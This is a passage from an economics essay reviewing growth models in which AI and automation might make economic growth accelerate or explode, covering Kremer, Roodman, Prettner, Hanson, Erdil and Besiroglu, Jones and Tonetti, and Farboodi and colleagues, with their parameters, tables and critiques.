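The historical figures are partly guesswork, which limits how far anyone can settle this. Roodman adopts error margins of 25% either way for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. He points out that estimates of ancient population aren't independent, because authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so their apparent agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. The evidence for income is thinner still. Where Roodman has population figures before 1500 but no income figures, he assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. His series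 therefore shows income per person falling slightly after the Black Death, although historians believe that survivors in Europe became richer.

He tested how much this matters by moving all the figures up or down by their full error margins, and the median explosion date changed only to 2043 or 2050. This supports the general shape of the data, since no plausible correction would make ancient growth as fast as modern growth, but it is weaker evidence of smoothness because the test moves every early figure in the same direction. Kremer adds that random errors work against his finding, because an estimate that is too low makes later growth look too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. The people who compiled his data also thought in terms of inventions followed by plateaus, so they had no reason to build his result into the figures.

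The Industrial Revolution may also account for most of the apparent acceleration. If it had special causes, such as new institutions or a lucky cluster of inventions, it would be a mistake to treat a curve fitted through it as a general law. Some of the evidence supports this concern. When Kremer ends his data in 1960, he finds a break in the relationship around 1800, and he accepts that research productivity may have jumped at that time. In Roodman's fit, growth exceeds the prediction by increasing amounts in 1820, 1870 and 1913. His equation also fits income per person poorly, because income took off so suddenly that the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BC.

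Kremer replies that the link between population and growth appears before the Industrial Revolution could have caused it. In his regional data, the link is statistically significant in India by 1600 and in China by 1750, and the isolated regions had diverged by 1500. This supports the mechanism, in which more people produce more ideas, better than the smooth curve. The long flat stretch in the farming era suggests that other factors determined when the large accelerations came.

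### Why the loop broke

More output no longer leads to more people, though the other links in the loop remain. Davidson dates this change, known as the demographic transition, to around 1880, when families in the richest countries started having fewer children as they became richer. The rest of the world followed later. Roodman reports that average births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

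Kremer derives the break from the feedback loop itself. While technology improves slowly, population growth keeps up with it and holds income near subsistence. But a larger population makes technology improve faster, until no feasible birth rate can keep up and income per person rises rapidly. Kremer also assumes, based on studies of fertility, that births fall once income is high enough. Higher wages make parents' time more expensive, and education gives them a reason to have fewer children and spend more on each. In the model, accelerating population growth therefore ends in higher incomes and slower population growth, which is roughly what happened.

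In the general form of the condition from Kremer's model, growth accelerates if r exceeds the share of income earned by inputs that do not grow with output. In Kremer's model, land is the only such input. Roodman gives an illustrative economy in which capital, people and education each earn 30% of income and land earns 10%. While population responds to output, r only has to exceed 0.1. Once it stops responding, the share earned by people is added to land's, and the threshold rises to about 0.4.

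Roodman's reworking of American research data for 1930–2015, with effort measured by spending, implies an r of about 0.25. Estimates of this ratio vary a great deal, but a value of 0.25 would produce acceleration before the demographic transition and none after it. Growth then depends on how fast the research workforce grows. If ideas get harder to find and population grows at a constant rate n, technology improves at r·n a year. Kremer shows that one set of parameters can cover both periods. With land's share at one third, population growth of 1% and technology growth of 2%, he gets λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, so r is 2. (His r and Roodman's differ by a factor of eight, which shows how loosely the long-run record pins the parameter down.)

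Davidson's argument about AI starts from this account of the break. If AI systems can replace people very effectively, both in producing goods and in research, the loop runs again. More output lets an economy build more AI systems, as it once let it raise more people. More AI systems produce more ideas, and more ideas raise output. In Roodman's illustrative economy, machines that took over the work of people would bring the threshold back from 0.4 to 0.1, and growth would accelerate again even if the returns to research did not improve.

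It could also accelerate faster than before. Machines have no childhood, so the limit on how quickly people can multiply would no longer apply.

Davidson argues that because growth accelerated before 1880, the new loop should by default make it accelerate again. This is his weakest step. History can support the claim that growth accelerates when all the important inputs respond to output, but it provides no test of whether machines can replace people so thoroughly. If some necessary work requires people, their share of income still counts towards the threshold. Returns to research may also be lower now than they were in farming societies. With an r of 0.25 and Kremer's generous land share of one third, even complete automation would not be enough to make growth accelerate.

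Davidson concludes that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain. He considers stagnation highly plausible too, because the theory that explains past acceleration also predicts slower growth as population growth declines. Roodman notes that even in the United Nations' high projection, world population growth falls from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. In the model, that decline would slow economic growth unless AI restores the feedback loop.

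### Fit with the seven facts

The model's main success is explaining the broad acceleration of world output over 10,000 years, which Nordhaus's model does not address. Evidence from isolated regions also supports its mechanism, although the model misses the long flat stretch of the farming era. None of this requires σ above 1. Roodman's version sets σ at exactly 1, below Nordhaus's 1.25 but still at the upper end of most estimates.

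Steady American growth and the huge rise in research effort rule out the simplest version, in which growth is proportional to the number of people. A version in which ideas get harder to find and higher output no longer leads to more people can fit both. Davidson uses it to explain growth over the last 80 years, when the number of researchers grew exponentially and just offset the rising difficulty of research. But this makes the steadiness of growth something of a coincidence, because American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, as Roodman notes, and growth in income per person did not fall with it.

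The loop explains little about capital and computers. Kremer's basic model contains no capital, and Roodman's assumes a constant capital share, so the recent rise in that share needs another explanation. With constant saving and steady growth, Roodman's kind of model gives a flat capital-output ratio, but so do most textbook models. Neither version explains why computing became so cheap while remaining a small part of the economy. For the loop to run again without population growth, machines would have to replace human work far more easily than current estimates of σ suggest.

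## Machines that can be built to do the work of people

The feedback loop between people and ideas broke because families stopped having more children as they got richer. Although businesses cannot buy more people, they might one day be able to buy machines that do everything a worker does. If these machines were cheap enough, growth would speed up even if no machine improved after that. This idea is therefore simpler than Nordhaus's model, in which capital has to get better every year.

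### Investment that buys workers

Prettner (2019), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth and the Labor Share*, added such machines to the textbook growth model. His production function can be written as

Y = K^α·(H + φa)^(1−α)

H is the number of human workers and K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles. The new term, a, is the stock of automation capital, and each unit does the work of φ (phi) people. The equation adds people and machine workers together, so they are perfect substitutes. The elasticity of substitution between ordinary capital and labour, σ, is 1, and α is ordinary capital's share of income.

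Without the new term, growth from investment alone eventually stops. If α is 0.35, doubling the buildings and vehicles while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 27%. Each round of investment adds less than the one before, until all saving goes into replacing worn-out equipment. But if machine workers are for sale, investors can buy labour as well as buildings. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, so the next round of investment is as productive as the last.

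Prettner finds that a particular split of saving between the two kinds of capital maximises growth. He also estimates that automation explains about 14% of the recent fall in labour's share of American income. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, object that savers see both kinds of capital as equally good stores of value, so both must earn the same return. They argue that this flaw invalidates his main findings. The 14% estimate therefore deserves little weight. Endless growth is still possible after the correction, though, because equal returns fix the ratio of ordinary capital to labour, and returns do not diminish while that ratio is fixed.

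The growth rate is then easy to calculate. Suppose a machine worker costs c dollars, and put a technology level A in front of the production function. When both kinds of investment earn the same return R,

R = A·α^α·(1−α)^(1−α) / c^(1−α)

Each dollar saved adds R dollars a year to output, and people save a fraction s of output, so before depreciation

growth of Y = s·R

Neither the number of people nor the size of the economy appears in these equations. If A and c are constant, growth is steady, and cheaper machine workers make it faster. Population growth only spreads the same output over more people. This fits Prettner's finding that long-run growth is lower when population grows faster, which is the opposite of what the models of people and ideas imply.

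### What a machine worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use this kind of model to ask how cheap the machines must be. The table applies the model to an economy about the size of the US economy, with $70 trillion of capital, 165 million workers, output of $27 trillion a year, a capital share of 0.35 and a saving rate of 20%. Labour income is then about $106,000 per worker, capital earns 13.5% a year, and A is about 1,755.

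| Price of a machine worker | Return on capital per year | Output growth per year, before depreciation | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $788,000 | 13.5% | 2.7% | $106,000 |
| $150,000 | 40% | 8% | $60,000 |
| $50,000 | 81% | 16% | $41,000 |
| $15,000 | 177% | 35% | $27,000 |

The top row is the break-even price, at which a machine that earns a worker's wage gives the same return as any other investment. Above that price, nobody builds machine workers. Just below it, people start to build them, but growth does not rise dramatically, because growth of 2.7% before depreciation is less than the economy needs to replace worn-out capital. The price has to fall by another factor of 16 for growth to reach 16%, and by a factor of more than 50 for growth to reach 35%. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the price of computing hardware halves about every two and a half years. At that pace, these declines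 would take about 10 and 14 years.

If machine workers at $50,000 appeared overnight, growth would start at about 43% a year, because labour would be very scarce relative to other capital. Output would rise sixfold in seven years before growth settled at 16%. By then the country would have about 2.4 billion machine workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million. The calculation also leaves out the rise in chip prices that demand on this scale would cause.

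The $15,000 figure is their rough estimate of the cost of running software as efficient as the human brain. They assume the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of the time, cost around $30,000 and could perform 4 × 10^15, of which they count 40% as usable. One chip could therefore run 1.6 workers, at about $19,000 each. They assume an electricity bill over the chip's three-year life that would double that. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost is nearer $150,000, and they consider explosive growth unlikely at the hardware prices of the time. These estimates leave out the cost of a body. A factory robot for spot welding costs about $100,000, so $50,000 may be optimistic for a machine that does physical work.

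Depreciation matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu leave it out of their main calculation because they say it is far below 30% a year, but a chip that lasts three years loses about that much. If machine workers lose 30% of their value a year and ordinary capital loses 5%, long-run growth falls from 35% to about 16% when machine workers cost $15,000, and from 16% to roughly zero when they cost $50,000. Growth falls this much even if investors shift money towards longer-lived capital to keep it as high as possible. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that an economy could make up for heavy depreciation by saving 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have done.

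Delays in investment reduce growth less. By their formula, an average wait of nearly three years between saving the money and putting the machines to work would cut growth from 35% to about 22%.

Another difficulty is what all the machine workers would produce. Doubling the population can double output by making twice as much of everything for twice as many people, but doubling the number of machines adds no consumers. For output to double, each person would have to consume twice as much, perhaps without any new products to buy. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth significantly harder if AI could not also speed up research. But they point out that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people would multiply output many times without new technology. They do not strongly endorse this calculation, because it simplifies so much, but treat it as evidence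 that explosive growth is "not unlikely".

### From faster growth to accelerating growth

Without continuing progress, cheap machine workers only raise the growth rate to a new constant level. Any continuing progress makes growth accelerate without bound, as in Nordhaus's model. If A rises by 1% a year, the return on capital rises at the same rate, and the growth rate doubles every 70 years. If the price of machine workers halves every two and a half years, the growth rate doubles in less than four years.

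The result changes if some input cannot be bought. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, published an early version of the model in 2001, with labour as the sum of human and machine workers. He deliberately assumed diminishing returns to all inputs taken together, to keep growth steady and his estimates conservative. Labour accounts for 25% of output in his example, ordinary capital for 50% and computers for 2%. The remaining 23% acts like the share of a fixed input such as land. Population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years, a fall of about 35% a year. While machine workers are too expensive to build, growth is

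(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

Once people build them, labour becomes another kind of computer. Its 25% joins the 2% in both places where computers appear:

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

World output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years, but the growth rate stays constant at 45% a year because the denominator in its formula is the fixed input's share, 23%. As that share approaches zero, the growth rate goes to infinity and no steady growth path exists. With a fixed input, growth also depends on continuing progress. If computer prices stopped falling and general technology stopped improving, growth in Hanson's model would fade away, however many machine workers people built.

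| Technical progress | Every input can be bought | Some input is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Steady growth | Growth fades out |
| Constant rate | Unbounded acceleration | Faster steady growth |
| Speeds up as output grows | Finite-time singularity | Finite-time singularity if progress responds strongly enough |

In the bottom row, as in the models of people and ideas, growth accelerates if r exceeds the income share of the fixed inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of 0.32, so growth would accelerate as long as land and other fixed inputs earned less than 32% of income.

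Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. With parameters that reproduce 4.3% growth at the start, the economy begins so close to the point where steady growth becomes impossible that it gets there once machines have taken over just 4% of labour's role. This is a reason to doubt the parameters, and Hanson used constant rates of technological progress for his main results.

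### Falling wages and who pays for the machines

In Nordhaus's model, wages keep rising unless machines replace workers perfectly. Once employers can buy machine workers, they won't pay a person more than it costs to employ a machine, so wages fall as the machines get cheaper. In the table above, wages drop from $106,000 to $27,000, although technical progress elsewhere in the economy could offset some of that. In Hanson's model, interest rates are constant and wages fall as fast as computer prices. People can still grow rich if they own capital, but not from their labour alone.

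This casts doubt on the assumption that the economy as a whole always saves 20%, because workers' savings pay for some of the new machines and the machines reduce workers' income. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, examine when automation can pay for itself. They take what the owners of ordinary capital and of artificial labour save, and subtract the cost of maintaining the whole system and extending automation to more tasks. If the result is zero or more, automation has reached what they call breakaway and can continue without any saving by workers.

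The economy in the example is far from breakaway. Capital earns $9.45 trillion a year, and its owners save $1.9 trillion of that at the common rate of 20%. Replacing 5% of the $70 trillion capital stock costs $3.5 trillion a year. The owners would have to save 37% of their income to maintain the existing stock, before automating anything new.

Edhan and Hellman show that breakaway can happen while some tasks still require people. The next step of automation can bring it closer even if that step lowers output, provided it moves enough income from workers to the owners of machines. In their model, machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, and the degree of substitutability determines whether more artificial labour lowers or raises total labour income. Breakaway does not by itself imply fast growth, but an economy that falls short of it could run out of money for automation as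 wages fell. Models with a constant saving rate cannot represent this possibility.

### The threshold and the fit with past data

As long as machine workers cost more than the break-even price, nobody builds them, and Prettner's equation reduces to the textbook one. The model then predicts steady growth, a constant capital share and a flat capital-output ratio, so it avoids the most serious failures of Nordhaus's model.

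The model fits this well because it makes almost no predictions of its own about the past. In Hanson's version, computer prices also collapse while computers earn only 2% of income. This matches the record, but he chose those numbers as inputs. The mechanism doesn't explain the acceleration of the last 10,000 years or the huge rise in research effort. It also doesn't explain the recent rise in capital's share, except for whatever part of Prettner's 14% holds up.

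The model also does not predict when the threshold will be reached. In a 1998 essay, Hanson put the switch to fast growth about a century and a half away. Another of his 1998 projections, cited in his 2001 paper, had the world economy starting to double every year or two around 2025. He noted that cheap computers would match the brain's computing power at about the same time. Hardware has roughly kept to this schedule, if the estimate of 10^15 operations a second for the brain is right. By 2023, enough chips to match one worker's brain cost far less than the break-even price, but world output is still growing by about 3% a year. The chips still lack software that lets them do a whole job, and hardware prices cannot be used to predict when it will arrive.

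Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say the threshold is reached when machines can do every essential task in production or research. This is a demanding condition because they count management and political decisions as essential tasks, so people would have to hand those over as well. Past the threshold, people and machines switch from complements to substitutes, and growth could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20–30% a year. They cite Korinek and Suh (2024) among economists who study AI that exceeds human ability across the full range of task complexity.

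Critics can object that economists have never measured anything close to perfect substitution. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ between capital and labour in the United States. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, objects to the near-perfect substitution in Prettner's line of models. In many places where firms adopted robots, demand for labour in the remaining tasks held steady or rose, which suggests a finite σ between workers and automation. In Yango's model, AI replaces people in some tasks but raises wages overall, unless σ is well above the standard estimates.

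These estimates describe machines that needed people to work alongside them, which is the usual reply to using them against the model. In Prettner's equation, σ between ordinary capital and labour is 1, only slightly above the range, and the perfect substitute is a separate kind of capital that did not exist when economists collected the data. This removes evidence against the model but provides none for it. The argument may also not need perfect substitution. Growiec and Prettner note that capital accumulation alone can sustain growth at some finite σ above 1, though how far above depends on the other parameters.

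By Hanson's estimates, a few exclusively human jobs would slow growth only moderately. If people kept a fifth of labour's role, perhaps because customers preferred a human waiter or nurse, growth after the transition would be 31% a year instead of 45%. This result depends on his assumption that σ is 1 between human work and everything else, so that plentiful machines can partly make up for scarce people. With a lower σ, the same jobs would slow growth much more.

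## Automating one task after another

Employers usually automate a worker's job one task at a time. Combine harvesters took over threshing, robots took over spot-welding, and software took over much of what travel agents did. Models built from tasks are the most direct answer to Hanson's challenge, because growth in them can eventually explode even when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. In these models, a machine is a perfect substitute for a person within a task, but the tasks are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the others.

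Joseph Zeira began this line of work in 1998. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019).

### How automation multiplies labour

If output requires a long list of tasks and σ between them is 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of all the tasks. Average speed works the same way, so a driver who covers half the distance at 30 miles an hour can't average more than 60, however fast she drives the other half. Economists call tasks that limit output in this way weak links.

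Machines do a fraction m of the tasks and people do the rest. Spreading K machines evenly gives each automated task K/m machines, and each human task gets L/(1−m) workers. If a machine or a worker can do one unit of any of their tasks a year, then

1/Y = m²/K + (1−m)²/L

This is an ordinary production function with σ = 0.5, with K/m² in place of capital and L/(1−m)² in place of labour. If people do 1% fewer tasks each year, effective labour rises by 2% a year, because the same people are concentrating on fewer tasks and those tasks are in short supply. No worker has to become better at anything. For other values of σ below 1, the exponent on (1−m) is 1/(1−σ), so at σ = 0.3 a 1% fall in the tasks people do raises effective labour by about 1.4%.

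Automation makes labour more effective but has the opposite effect on capital, because it spreads capital over more tasks. In a model with only these two inputs, it therefore looks like labour-augmenting progress combined with a fall in the quality of capital. Steady growth in textbook models requires labour-augmenting progress, which automation provides here.

Suppose the workforce is constant, people save 20% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and firms automate 1% of the remaining human tasks a year. Once machines do most tasks, growth settles at 2% a year, the capital stock at 2.9 years of output, and capital's share of income at 35%. Capital's share stays constant because automating new tasks raises it as much as adding machines to already automated tasks lowers it.

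Automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year can go on indefinitely, because some tasks always remain. If people start out doing half of all tasks, it takes nearly 400 years before they do only 1%, and even then they earn 65% of income.

But if machines take over the last task, the labour term disappears from the equation, leaving Y = K. In the example, which keeps the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.5 throughout, output nearly triples at once. Growth jumps from 2% to 15% a year, which is the 20% of output that people save minus 5% depreciation. As in the previous section's economy, investors can now buy every input, so any continuing improvement in machines makes growth accelerate.

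If people keep even 1% of the tasks forever, though, output can't exceed 10,000 units per worker, however many machines there are. Such an economy would be enormously rich, but it would eventually stop growing unless workers got better at their tasks.

### Measuring seventy years of automation

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They have revised their numbers several times. The figures below come from their draft of 29 March 2026 unless another date appears.

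They allow machines and people to improve at different rates in each task, and add a third source of progress that covers everything else. TFP growth is then

other progress + people's improvement + capital's share × gap

where the gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the first two terms together come to −0.1% a year, capital's share averages 35% and the gap is 3.6 percentage points. The total is TFP growth of 1.2% a year.

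This formula has no separate term for automation because a firm switches a task to machines when they become as cheap as workers, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machines keep improving at a task where workers would not have improved.

To estimate the gap, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what fraction of tasks machines did at each date. No statistical agency collects this data, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7% of the tasks people still did each year.

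Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so this rate of automation raises effective labour by about 2.4% a year. Effective labour actually grew by 2.3% a year, so automation accounts for all of the growth, and the first two terms of the formula add up to almost zero.

The last column of the table shows how much TFP growth each industry would have lost if machines had improved as they did but had never taken over another task.

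| Industry | Remaining human tasks automated per year | TFP growth per year | Gap between machines and people | TFP growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 4.2% | 12.8% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 5.5 points | 57% |
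| Retail trade, from 1987 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The 87% follows from weak links. If machines had been confined to the tasks they did in 1950, they would have become so good at those tasks that further improvement would hardly have mattered. Capital's share would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42%. The other industries lose less partly because most of their data start in 1987, so the losses have less time to build up.

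The gaps and losses in the table are minimum estimates if the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average human task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines. People are slow at arithmetic and good at walking, so firms automated arithmetic.

The ChatGPT estimates are a more serious weakness. If the true rate of automation in private business was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Nearly all TFP growth could then have come from better workers and other progress, and the main historical finding would no longer hold. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measure the key "weak link" in their results. That draft reported a gap of at least 5 points and attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to automation. Markus'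 Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a February summary of their talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

The framework resolves the conflict in the seven facts between a σ below 1 and a rising capital share, because automation pushes the share up while better machines push it down. When Jones and Tonetti treat the economy as having only two inputs, the quality of capital falls by 1.0% a year, whereas Nordhaus's simulation has it rising by 10%. They calculate their figure as what remains after accounting for labour and TFP, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it shows how rapid improvement in machines can coexist with a flat capital-output ratio.

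The evidence also favours weak links over Zeira's original approach, which in effect sets σ between tasks at 1. Capital's share would then equal the fraction of tasks that machines do. That fraction rose by 48 percentage points according to the ChatGPT estimates, but capital's share rose by only 7.

Income from computers as a share of value added in private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. This fall also fits a σ below 1, which implies that the economy spends a smaller share of its income on an input as that input becomes more abundant.

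### Infinite software

Jones and Tonetti illustrate weak links by asking what would happen if software became infinitely productive. At σ = 0.5, every task adds a term to 1/Y, and the size of that term relative to the total equals the task's share of income. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. Making it infinitely productive removes 2% of 1/Y, so output rises by about 2%. In general, if the tasks earn a share s of income, output is multiplied by

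(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

They repeat the exercise for all cognitive work, which they define as anything a person could do remotely with a computer, and assume it earns a third of GDP.

| σ between tasks | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

These gains are small partly because the calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed. If machines did all cognitive work, the people who do it now could take other jobs. If they did those jobs as well as the people already in them, the labour available for the remaining human tasks would double. Output would then rise by 48% instead of 19% at σ = 0.3, and it would double at σ = 0.5. Reinvesting the extra output would raise it further.

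The 2% figure for software also covers only what the economy now pays for software. Unlimited software might take over tasks that people do today, and the relevant share of income would then be much larger. The example is a sound argument against expecting huge gains from improving the tasks that computers already do, but it can't show how far automation will spread.

### Growth that explodes slowly

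To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. The economy spends a constant fraction of output on research, which produces ideas. Ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks and output rises, which pays for more research. Because research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, automating production automates research too. Ideas also get harder to find, with a research returns ratio r of one third.

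Jones and Tonetti run the model in two ways. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of private business, and machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. In the second, every machine in the economy improves as fast as machines did in the computer industry, and the gap is 9.5 points. People improve by 0.5% a year in both, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

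The long-run outcome depends on whether machines can eventually do every task, which the historical data can't reveal.

| Tasks left to people in the long run | Capital's share | Growth if past patterns continue | Growth if all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after some date | Rises to 100% | Explodes eventually | Explodes by about 2060 |
| A fraction that shrinks towards zero | Settles near 37% | Climbs slowly towards 19% a year | Explodes by about 2060 |
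| A few per cent for ever | Falls to zero | Rises, then falls to a low rate | Rises, then falls to a low rate |

If past patterns continue, all three cases look the same for 75 years. Growth per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on a path of constant growth. If all machines instead improve like computers, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

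The middle row of the table depends on a number called Φ (phi), which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Roughly speaking, Φ − 1 plays the role of ε in the equation dx/dt = x^(1+ε), so growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Below 1, growth per person settles at

n·Φ/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95 for private business, which with population growth of 1% gives the 19% in the table. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and a Φ just above 1 would give an explosion. The parameters in the January draft were on the explosive side of this line. The data are far too rough to locate Φ that precisely, so the model can't tell whether the historical pattern ends in a singularity or in fast steady growth.

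For the computer industry, Φ is 2.06, and the simple equation gives infinite output after about 23 years. The full model takes about 40 years because people still do some of the tasks. Weak links delay the explosion but don't prevent it unless they are permanent.

Both simulations are hard to take literally. The historical one starts with "other" progress of −0.6% a year, an unexplained drag on growth that the authors let fade to zero. Removing this drag would raise growth by about 0.6 percentage points, slightly more than the increase they project by 2075, so part of the slow acceleration may come from this assumption rather than from automation. The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth at more than twice the actual American rate. It shows what would follow if the whole economy began to behave like the computer industry, which had not happened by 2020.

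The projections have also changed since January, when the model had a single calibration, in which output was 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides dated 1 May, Jones (2026) reported slightly higher growth than in the March draft for the scenario in which past patterns continue. He also renamed the fast scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady improvement of computer chips, and its growth now reached 13%, faster than in March. According to a July account of the work, growth in this scenario reaches 13% in 2040, and σ is now 0.2.

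### How quickly people run out of tasks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the two groups disagree about growth largely because economists regard weak links as a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (July 2026), accepts weak links but rejects Jones and Tonetti's projections. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than they assume.

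The blogger argues that the trend in the economic data comes from machines built for one purpose at a time. AI systems began to learn in ways that transfer between tasks about a decade ago, and the data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect. The blogger cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing a rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The blogger expects the same pattern in physical work, with robots matching a typical worker by around 2030. Growth would still face bottlenecks after that, such as energy, but human labour would mostly not be one of them.

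Jones and Tonetti base their slower pace on the historical record. They estimate that the rate of automation in private business has stayed near 2% a year since 1950, slowing slightly since 2000. Jones adds that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that driverless cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a famous 2005 race for them. He and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping a confused dementia patient through the night. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

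The two forecasts differ widely. At the historical rate, the share of tasks that people still did in 2023, 19%, would take about 40 years to halve. Reaching 1% by 2030 would mean automating about a third of the remaining tasks every year, which is 20 times the historical rate and 8 times the rate in the computer industry. Evidence from software partly supports the critics, since its rate of automation has risen substantially over time. But automation in Jones and Tonetti's sense requires firms to find machines cheaper than people and switch to them, so progress on tests of AI does not by itself count as automation.

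The blogger also claims that the Jones and Tonetti model would produce the growth he or she expects if automation were fast. A rough calculation supports this only in part. If machines took over every remaining task in 2030 at no cost, with σ at 0.3 and capital's share at 42%, output would rise by about 45% at once. Growth would then follow Nordhaus's equation for an economy in which capital earns all the income.

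Jones and Tonetti use a saving rate of 20%, depreciation of 5% and a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output. If machines keep improving at the historical rate of about 4% a year, growth is 11% in 2030 and 17% in 2040. If they all improve by 10% a year, as in the computer industry, growth is 17% in 2030 and 37% in 2040. A forecast of 30% growth therefore depends on machines improving much faster than they have, as well as on early automation, though faster research could bring about that improvement.

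Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His essay on the subject appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* this summer. The journal's managing editor presents its message as modest gains in the medium term in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

### Machines that learn from the work itself

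Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, replace Nordhaus's constant rate of improvement with learning from data. Production generates data as a by-product, as when call centres record conversations or cars record journeys. AI systems trained on those data get better at the task, and firms automate it once machines become cheaper than the workers who helped to train them. The data don't wear out, so improvement continues for as long as production does.

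Whether machines eventually do every task depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, and on η (eta), which can be read as the percentage improvement in a machine from 1% more data. If machines do two tasks and have more data on one of them, firms produce more of that task, which may widen its lead in data. Output of an automated task is proportional to machine productivity to the power σ, and hence to data to the power σ·η. If σ·η is below 1, the task with less data catches up in relative terms, and machines end up doing everything. Machines can concentrate on the tasks they already do well, and leave others to people permanently, if σ·η is above 1.

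When tasks are complements and data have diminishing returns, both parameters are below 1, so automation always becomes complete in the long run. As in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, complementarity makes the scarce tasks hold output back, but here it also keeps up production of those tasks, which generates the data needed to automate them.

Data from one task can also help automate another. Farboodi and colleagues show that if chains of such spillovers connect all tasks, automation becomes complete whatever the values of σ and η. In the short run, however, automation can be very uneven. A core of sectors that share data may automate quickly while the rest of the economy still depends on people.

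If the stock of capital is fixed, automating every task takes a long time because the fraction left to people declines as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, it would be 10% in year 10, 1% in year 100 and 0.1% in year 1,000. Machines could do the last tasks, but not yet cheaply enough.

When the economy can build more machines, growth explodes in finite time. Near full automation, output is roughly proportional to D^η·K, where D is the stock of data and K is the stock of machines. Data and machines both accumulate in proportion to output, so the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to K^η. This is the equation dx/dt = x^(1+ε) again, with η in place of ε. Farboodi and colleagues prove that growth explodes even if the returns to data diminish steeply and machines wear out quickly.

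Modelling automation as one task after another resolves both theoretical objections to Nordhaus's model. Machines improve because the economy produces data, and capital and labour need not be gross substitutes at the start. The two are perfect substitutes within each task, and as machines take over, they gradually become perfect substitutes in the economy as a whole. Wages rise at first, then stagnate as falling demand for human work offsets the gains from better machines.

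The date at which output becomes infinite could be very far off. As in the earlier example with ε at 0.1, an η of 0.1 would put it 500 years away. The result also requires data to keep improving machines without limit in every task. If machines reach a ceiling in some tasks, or if some kinds of work leave no useful data, human labor still limits output. Past growth offers little evidence either way, because AI trained on large amounts of data is recent.

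### Buying automation with computing power

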